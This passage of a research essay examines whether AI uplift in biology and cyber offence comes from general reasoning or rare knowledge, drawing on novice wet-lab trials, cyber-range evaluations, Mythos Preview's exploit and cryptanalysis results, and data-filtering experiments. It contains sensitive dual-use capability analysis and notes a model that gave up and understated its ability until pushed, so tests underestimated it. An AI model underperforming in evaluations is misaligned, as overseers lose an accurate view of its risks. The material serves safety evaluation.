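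The trial's five tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The first task was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

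Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is reasonable if "large" means at least a tripling. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry,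 Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The respondents' predictions were also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it.

There were more successes on the separate tasks, and the AI group did somewhat better, with a higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% with AI, 62.5% without). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

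Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this type 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than one chosen in advance.

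They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final completion of the DNA assembly task. These leads are not independent evidence, because a person who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way, so a few successful people can put their group ahead at many steps. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated the probability that AI had helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

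### Where the novices went wrong

One reading of the trial is that the models' advice was good enough but the participants lacked the hands-on skill to carry it out. It fits this reading that both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, even though the AI group had used models more often than any one website. Sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are probably easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

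The records of the DNA assembly task suggest a different explanation. Participants had to compare genetic sequences and choose the correct pieces, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner, but its requests were no more likely to be right.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans followed this up in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026 that used the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task, but only 29 of those 60 had a plan that could have worked. According to the notebooks, 27 of the other 31 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and 4 used an unsuitable method. The original analysis had made the bench work look like the main obstacle, because it counted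 56 people as requesting the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded. Many of those 56 had requested several wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had gone wrong in planning, before the bench work mattered. Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who made good choices at the computer may also have been more careful at the bench.

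This supports the premise better than the headline result does. The participants had the full sequences, so the models could work from supplied information, but the models still made mistakes. They lacked either skill at a computational problem or know-how specific to that kind of problem, and later models have more of it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The older models also did much worse with badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask.

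Hands-on skill may still have mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed. But some of those failures could have come from bad advice about a later step rather than poor manual skill.

The trial also has some evidence about the participants' own general skill, because everyone took a test of nonverbal reasoning, the ability measured by puzzles with shapes and patterns. In the internet group, a higher score went with nearly double the odds of success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). Prior experience with biology did not predict success. This is what one would expect if general skill were the limiting factor, but nobody in the trial had much experience, so an effect of know-how would have been hard to detect.

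The odds ratio in the AI group was 1.84, almost the same as in the other group, and a direct test found no sign of a difference between the two (P = 0.90). The AI group's result was not statistically significant, since its interval (0.94 to 3.62) includes 1, but this is not evidence that AI made up for weaker reasoning. The analysis was exploratory and covered only one task, so it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

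### Assisted novices and models working alone

AI helps much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT and LAB-Bench. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four task sets that experts had attempted.

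The ratio is large partly because accuracy without AI was so low. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were wrong even with AI. The study also had weaknesses. Ten participants did most of the question-and-answer tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. A few participants identified questions whose answers were online, though the researchers had asked them not to look for them.

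A model that answered once, on its own, often did better than novices working with models, even though the novices could use several models, ask follow-up questions and take hours to compare answers. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices have the same trouble in the laboratory, because they don't know enough to recognise a wrong answer or see what to ask next.

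It helps to separate the model's contribution from the user's. The chance that an assisted novice gets a step right is roughly

P = a × u

Here a is the chance that the model gives correct advice when someone asks properly, and u is the chance that the user asks properly, believes the advice and manages to carry it out. Scores on VCT and ProtocolQA are evidence about a, while the preference for video and the link with nonverbal reasoning are evidence about u. The difference between an assisted novice and a model alone on a computer task shows how much performance is lost because u is below 1.

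The completion rates in the Active Site trial depend on both the model's factor, a, and the user's factor, u, which is why people could read them in opposite ways. If u is 0.2, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of success only from 0.10 to 0.18. A forecast from average loss can cover only a. The two factors are not independent, because a model that understands vague questions and notices a user's misunderstandings also raises u. In the trial, though, people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at.

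The other evidence from hands-on work is thin. In 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten staff members who had never worked in a wet lab. Over three days they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, some using o1 and the internet and others using only the internet. The AI group did slightly better, but ten people are far too few to rule out chance. Both hands-on trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may be a poor guide to current models. In discussing its own precautions, OpenAI acknowledges that further wet-lab studies could change its judgement of GPT-6 Astra.

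In trials with experts, users' inexperience affects the results much less. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a difficult virology procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete and correct protocol. In a second trial, on whole attack scenarios, no plan was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

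We would expect the drop to 4.3 errors if better models give better help to people who can judge it. But Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, so either the trial was noisy or newer models don't always help more. These trials also scored written plans, so they didn't measure what the biologists could have done in the laboratory. Anthropic judges that the later Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

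### Whether troubleshooting is general skill or know-how

The results so far suggest that troubleshooting often depends on something other than rare facts. A critic of the counterargument could accept this and still reject its conclusion, because troubleshooting may depend on domain know-how rather than general reasoning. If so, a model could become a much better reasoner, with a much lower average loss, without getting better at troubleshooting virus experiments.

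The best support for this view comes from research on doctors, since diagnosis is a form of troubleshooting. In *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) watched physicians work through simulated cases, with actors playing some of the patients. Doctors whom colleagues regarded as excellent diagnosticians used much the same general method as the others, thinking of a few explanations early and then testing them. A doctor's performance on one case poorly predicted the same doctor's performance on another. Researchers call this content specificity, and usually explain it by saying that success depends on what the doctor knows about the disease in question rather than on a general skill of diagnosis.

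A weak link between single cases doesn't rule out a general skill, however. As an illustration, suppose that scores on any two cases have a correlation of 0.2. The standard formula for the reliability of an average over n cases is

reliability = 0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1))

The reliability is 0.2 with one case, so only a fifth of the differences between doctors reflect something that carries over to other cases. It rises to 0.8 with 16 cases, so doctors who look inconsistent from one patient to the next can still be ranked fairly well by their average over many cases.

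This matters for dangerous tasks because a long project involves many different failures. A general troubleshooting skill that helps only slightly with each one could make a large difference to the whole project. But if a project depends on overcoming one unusual obstacle, know-how about that obstacle could matter more than all of the person's or model's other abilities.

Content specificity may not apply to models in the way it applies to people. A doctor has time to see many cases in only one speciality. A large language model has been trained on case reports, textbooks and forum discussions from nearly every field, so it may have acquired know-how in all of them. Even if a critic is right that troubleshooting is know-how, a better model may still have it.

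Scores on the biology tests are consistent with this reply. GPT-5.5 beat every expert in SecureBio's samples on VCT, a general molecular biology test and the human pathogens test, although the experts often answered only some of the questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best model in an earlier round outperformed 94% of virologists on VCT even within their own specialities, which a human generalist would not normally do. High scores, including those on TroubleshootingBench, could still come from either general reasoning or know-how.

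If dangerous AI skills come from know-how, models should be weakest on subjects that little has been written about. Failed experiments are one such subject, because scientists publish far fewer failures than successes, and a laboratory's explanation of why an experiment failed may exist only in a notebook.

One recent result suggests that obscure knowledge is also improving from one model to the next. SecureBio's World-Class Bio test consists of open questions about niche biology that only a handful of specialists can answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, which was its largest gain on any of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Its gain on VCT was only about two points. The World-Class Bio gain could mean that the newer model recalled more facts, or that it was better at working out answers that specialists know from experience, since the test includes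 questions on experimental design. In either case, this weak area improved along with the others. SecureBio's biologists also questioned the model by hand and found that it still needed human input because of limits in its judgement.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes suggest another reason for caution about forecasts from text-based measures. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with American nuclear weapons designers to argue that design depends on judgement that newcomers learn by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Countries that had information from an earlier programme still had to redo much of the work. Britain, for example, tested its first bomb more than five years after deciding to build one, even though some of its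 scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers retired without training successors, the ability to make such weapons could partly disappear, even with the documents intact.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) used the histories of state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to make a similar case about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons*. The cult had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Soviet specialists needed years to make a process from one plant work at another, even with written instructions and help from people who knew the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that much of the necessary knowledge belonged to teams and depended on local conditions and good management.

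Neither average loss nor a recall test such as WMDP measures tacit knowledge. A model could predict every published sentence about a procedure and still have no information about the unwritten habits of the people who make it work. VCT and TroubleshootingBench come closer to measuring this knowledge because experienced scientists wrote their questions, but the questions can cover only the tacit knowledge that those scientists could put into words.

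The history of these programmes is a limited guide to present risks. There were few of them, much about them remains secret, and several had poor management or political interference as well as gaps in skill. Nobody in them could describe a failed experiment to an AI system trained on most of the published literature. The programmes also had aims, such as large-scale production, that a small group might not share.

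In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different things. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually doesn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, and communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group that works together. They estimate that a supervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days and learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months, but that learning to diagnose a failure no document describes takes years. They conclude that a lack of basic laboratory skill is a poor defence, because hundreds of thousands of people already have that skill.

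The Active Site trial supports them on the basic skills. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher or AI, although biologists usually learn this from a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. The trial is a weaker test of their claim about expert judgement, because its tasks were standard and had well-known solutions.

If Jia and colleagues are right about how long each skill takes to learn, the most durable barrier is diagnosing unfamiliar failures. This is also the skill that looks most like reasoning, and models are getting better at it. Manual technique is the hardest skill to convey in text, but by their account people learn it the fastest, through practice. Some manual work may also become a programming task. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to write code for a robot that moves liquids between containers, and GPT-5.5 outperformed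 the median expert across the set of tasks that includes this test.

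## Planning and carrying out cyberattacks in many steps

Computer security is in some ways a better test of the premise than laboratory work, because a model can do nearly everything itself. Hands-on skill hardly matters, and the results don't depend on a novice who may misunderstand the advice. Many of the facts are also public, including the code of open-source software, its manuals and the lists of its past flaws. The layout of a particular company's network is usually secret, but an intruder can learn much of it by looking around once inside. A lack of rare facts should therefore seldom stop a capable model. If general skill is the main limit on any dangerous task, it should be the main limit on this one.

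### How Mythos Preview came by its skill

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that attack a system through such flaws. At first, the company gave it only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, so they could fix their software before other models became as capable.

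Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill. They attribute it to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This explanation is close to the premise that dangerous skills depend on general reasoning that average training loss measures, but it comes from the developer, and outsiders can't check it without knowing what the training contained.

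The results they report are better evidence than the explanation. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers have since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for these flaws. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

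This is the half of the two-by-two experiment in which both the weaker and the stronger model have the key facts. Knowing about the flaws helped Opus 4.6 very little, so something else limited it. That could have been general reasoning or know-how about exploits, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Carlini and colleagues also had the model search for unreported flaws, which it could not have memorised. Each run began with a program's source code, a private copy of the program to experiment on, and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this as often as necessary. One of the flaws it found was 27 years old. The model may still have relied on know-how from its training, because a new flaw can resemble thousands of old ones that it has read about.

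The conditions were also very favourable. The search that found the 27-year-old flaw took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, and for most of the flaws in question an automatic tool can confirm whether they are real. Even an unreliable agent eventually succeeds when attempts are cheap and success is easy to recognise, but a biologist whose cells have died has neither advantage.

Users' inexperience seems to matter less here than it did in the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning, so the engineers did not have to understand the model's advice or carry it out themselves.

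### Tests on simulated networks

Finding one flaw is only part of an attack on an organisation. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to combine separate pieces into a complete attack worried Anthropic most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks with flaws built into them.

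The best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Models have improved quickly on this range. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and AISI reports that it was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In later testing, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished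 in 6 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a shorter range that imitates an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

If every step had the same independent chance of success, finishing 3 times in 10 would require succeeding at each step about 96% of the time, and finishing 6 times in 10 would require about 98%. But the steps probably aren't equally hard. In the first set of tests, the seven attempts that fell short must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with the 12 or so expected if every step were equally hard. Seven attempts are too few to prove much, but we would expect this result if most failures came at a few difficult steps in the later part of the attack.

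Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps with the larger budget, and Mythos Preview completed about six more than Opus 4.6 at that same budget. On this range, then, ten times the tokens helped about as much as moving to the next generation of model. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs only about $85.

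Other tests show the same effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks and rated each model by how long the tasks it could handle would take a human. Raising one OpenAI model's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased this time from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The study found that the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, developers would need about ten months to achieve the same gain with new models.

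A larger budget lets a model explore the network more, make more attempts after a failure and do more checking, but it doesn't add to what the model learned in training. So missing knowledge from training can't have been what stopped the models at smaller budgets on steps they completed at larger ones. They either already had the knowledge they needed or could find it in the network. This supports the premise, but it is a problem for forecasting from average loss, because a model's average loss is the same at both budgets.

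Larger budgets don't get every model past every step. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell whether such a stall means that the model lacks the security skill for that step or can't sustain a long plan. That distinction matters most for the premise. Researchers could investigate it by starting the model just after the step where it stalled. If the model then continued easily, it more likely lacked a particular skill. If it soon stalled again, at steps it can do in isolation, the cause would more likely be trouble sustaining a long plan.

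The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-defended network. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can explore as much as its budget allows. In a real intrusion, a clumsy search might alert a defender who closes the way in. That would make information harder to gather, and a single mistake might end the attack.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a result that depended much less on searching through code. Mythos Preview found an attack that roughly halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers had entered it in a US government competition for methods that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.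 The attack reduced the expected work to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics HAWK is based on. The researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the method from the competition on July 29. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack endangered no existing system.

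The model can't have recalled this attack, because nobody had published it, and the expertise didn't come from the supervisor either. But the model did get important facts from published papers, including a good idea of where to look. It began with an extensive literature review and had access to papers throughout. Researchers had earlier proved that a certain mathematical discovery would make an attack possible, but had left open whether anyone could make that discovery for HAWK.

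HAWK's human reviewers could read the same papers as the model but had not found the attack, which suggests that the limiting factor was reasoning rather than access to facts. The comparison is loose, because we don't know how many hours any reviewer spent on this line of attack, and few of them would have had $100,000 to spend on it. Anthropic also chose to publish its strongest results, so the case shows what the model can do at its best but is little evidence of how often it succeeds.

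The discovery depended on error correction. Anthropic ran several copies of the model together, and two of them investigated the decisive idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to make it work, and both accepted it after exchanging messages. A single copy might well have stopped at the wrong conclusion.

A second result from the same work shows that a test can easily miss an ability. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In its first runs, the model found nothing and said that the problem was too hard. A researcher then told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. After that and a few more short messages, mostly telling it to aim higher, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. The encouragement did not change the model's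 knowledge or skill, so anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have badly underestimated it.

### Whether targeted training explains the skill

Heavy training on programming could also explain these results. Developers favour code for reinforcement learning because a computer can run it and check the result in seconds. This training could make models good at security without making them much better at anything else. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. When Anthropic (2026) announced its programme to repair critical software with the model, it described a new "level of coding capability", which is a narrower claim than one about general reasoning.

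If this explanation is right, the evidence from cyber operations shows little about biology, where checking a result can take weeks and developers can't run millions of practice attempts.

The best evidence for it comes from Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, scored 54.4% on a test of exploit writing, more than twice its predecessor's score. Yet noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two models share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

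This is close to a natural experiment on average loss as a predictor of dangerous skills. The two models came from the same pretraining, so they had the same average loss when it ended, but one scored more than twice as high as the other on a dangerous skill. Average loss can't explain any of that difference, though it could still explain why both models are far better than those of 2024.

The case is less decisive about what kind of skill improved. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) describes the post-training as programming exercises in simulated developer workstations, with rewards for success. Z.ai calls the resulting security skill "emergent", an account much like Anthropic's. If both companies are right, training on ordinary programming also improves the ability to attack software. Programming skill would then be more general than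 a critic might expect, but this wouldn't show that it extends beyond computers.

Knowing whether Mythos Preview also improved in unrelated subjects would help decide between the explanations. The biologists in Anthropic's trial made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence against the claim by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, that the model was "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than the one before.

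Mythos Preview also scored 5.8 points above the trend on a measure of general ability, according to a statement by Anthropic quoted in a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of extra progress. This is only moderate evidence of a general improvement, because better programming would also raise the score if many of the underlying tests involve code.

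OpenAI reached a similar level at almost the same time. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single skills, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 passed only 52.4%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that sceptics have used the similarity between the two models to argue that Anthropic exaggerated. The similarity also suggests a shared cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause is better reasoning or intensive training on code, because both companies have been working on both.

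Cyber skill seems to be improving about as fast as programming skill. Help Net Security reports that AISI finds its cyber estimates consistent with METR's measurements of software engineering, where the length of task that models can handle has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The match could be a coincidence, but there would be no particular reason to expect it if security skill depended mainly on rare facts about attacks.

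### Whether open-weight models lag further behind in cyber

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This lag offers another test of whether cyber skill closely follows general ability. If it does, open-weight models should be about as far behind in cyber as they are overall. A much longer lag in cyber would suggest that cyber skill also depends on something else, such as training that the leading closed developers do more of.

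Two recent estimates seem to show that open-weight models lag further behind closed models on cyber tasks than on general benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published that December, used an index of general benchmarks and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, was only 93 days behind.

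These estimates aren't enough to conclude that the lag in cyber is twice as long, because they concern different models at different dates and use different tests. They may also count time differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Raschka's figure grew to 93 days only because another 29 days had passed. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 two months before Epoch AI published its estimate, so the choice of end date alone could change that figure by up to two months.

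Progress at the frontier also comes in jumps, which can distort a lag measured in months. If an open-weight model scored one point below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, the latest closed model it matched might be Opus 4.6, from February. That one point would add two months to the lag.

The difference between the lags is smaller when they are measured with more similar methods. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had been about four months behind on average on its own general index since January 2026. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on its cyber tasks, while Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months on long tasks. Both comparisons still suggest a somewhat longer lag in cyber.

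Evaluations of a single model, GLM-5.2, disagree even on that. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on both kinds of task and rated it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, but similar to the newer Opus 4.6 in cyber. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same model's general lag at 3.4 months. The table gives approximate lags at the time of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026.

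| Evaluator | Lag in cyber | Lag in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 4 months | 6 months |
| AISI, single tasks | 4 months | not tested |
| AISI, simulated networks | 7 months | not tested |
| yaroslavvb | not tested | 3.4 months |

In CAISI's tests, the model was further behind in general ability than in cyber. The two estimates of its general lag differ by 2.6 months, which is most of the apparent difference between Epoch AI's cyber figure and Raschka's general one. AISI found a longer lag on the networks, where a model has to plan and keep going, than on single tasks. That would fit the view that general skill is harder to match than particular security skills, but AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

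The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. If a cyber index contains more private tests than a general index, it will show a longer lag for that reason alone. Long lags also occur on harmless subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture.

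A fair comparison would test the same open-weight and closed models on cyber and general tasks at the same time, with equal token budgets and similar software tools. The general tasks should exclude security, and both sets of tasks should be private. Researchers would also need one rule for turning scores into dates, and enough models to tell a consistent difference from the quirks of one release. Reporting programming separately would help, because if open-weight models trailed equally in cyber and programming but less in subjects without code, training on code would explain the cyber gap better than general reasoning would.

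## Removing hazardous text from training, and whether models can work the facts out

Models that attack software seldom lack facts for long, because so much about software is public. To see what happens when the facts are missing, researchers have run data-filtering experiments. They delete the text on one subject before training, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on everything.

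Filtering hazardous text directly tests the counterargument that general skill is enough, because it removes facts but leaves general training almost intact. If it were enough, the filtered model would do about as well on the deleted subject as the unfiltered one. If the filtered model does much worse, two models can have nearly the same average loss but very different abilities in a dangerous subject.

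### Filtering biology text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology close to biological threats. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to match the unfiltered model's token count.

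The clearest test of recall was a completion-style version of the WMDP biology questions. The prompt contains only the question, and the researchers measure the probability the model gives each possible answer, corrected for length. The model can't compare the options, so the answers are harder to guess. On 1,076 of these questions, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

The researchers observed no loss on unrelated subjects. Their tests covered 53 academic and professional subjects other than biology, as well as physical common sense, everyday inferences, and predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context. These tests are fairly easy, and a model of this size can't do much hard reasoning, so the experiment could have missed damage to more advanced skills. Still, the result is striking because general scores did not fall even though the filter was crude.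 It deleted one document in twelve, which removes a lot of harmless biology and thousands of times as much text as there would be on a subject that makes up one token in 100,000.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with the relevant facts in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Because a short passage fixed the problem, the filtered models were missing facts, by the rough test for telling facts from know-how.

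This result fits the all-needed model, because k fell almost to zero when the filter deleted the facts and rose again when the researchers supplied them. It is much weaker evidence about s, because each abstract contained the answer and the language model only had to find it. The filter must also have deleted know-how, such as accounts of why experiments failed. One abstract can't replace that, and the recall questions didn't test for it.

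So the experiment shows that general competence doesn't guarantee recall of a rare subject, and that average loss can't reveal whether a developer has filtered that subject out of the training data. It can't show what limits performance on dangerous tasks, because the models never attempted any. They weren't trained to follow instructions, and they didn't use tools or carry out multi-step plans. They were also small. Training one took about 2 × 10^22 operations by the usual approximation, and the largest runs now use several thousand times as many.

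Some researchers removed toxic text from training and found that the resulting models were sometimes no safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, filtering should also do little to general skill, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

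### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep models from learning it without weakening their knowledge of biology. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, so they were too small to have any really dangerous skill.

Rathi and Radford compared two methods. Document filtering deletes a whole text if a classifier judges it to be medical. Token filtering removes only the medical words and phrases and keeps the rest of the document. The difference matters because models learn from fragments. They give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It was trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and researchers could get some basic French out of it.

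The results come as a "compute slowdown", which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against their training compute, with both on logarithmic scales.
2. Measure the filtered model's loss on the same medical text.
3. Read off the plot how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach that loss.
4. Divide the compute that the filtered model used by the answer.

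In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the stricter form of token filtering, which replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, caused a slowdown of more than 7,000. The filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a large ratio of compute corresponds to a much smaller ratio of losses. If medical loss followed the curve that Kaplan and colleagues found for general text, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher. The 7,000 figure is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, so the matching unfiltered model was apparently smaller than any they trained, and they would have had to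 extrapolate. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering is large enough that this uncertainty hardly matters.

The filtered model would probably need more than 7,000 times as much compute to catch up with an unfiltered one, because its medical loss falls more slowly as compute increases.

Results on other tests were consistent with the losses. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model in subjects far from medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Another language model judged answers to common health questions and rated the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

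The slowdown also grew with model size in this range. If general skill could make up for missing text, one would expect the slowdown to shrink as models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a few examples in the prompt.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Filtering has worked less well in biological sequence models, which learn to predict proteins or DNA much as language models learn to predict text. Some developers leave viral data out of the training data as a precaution.

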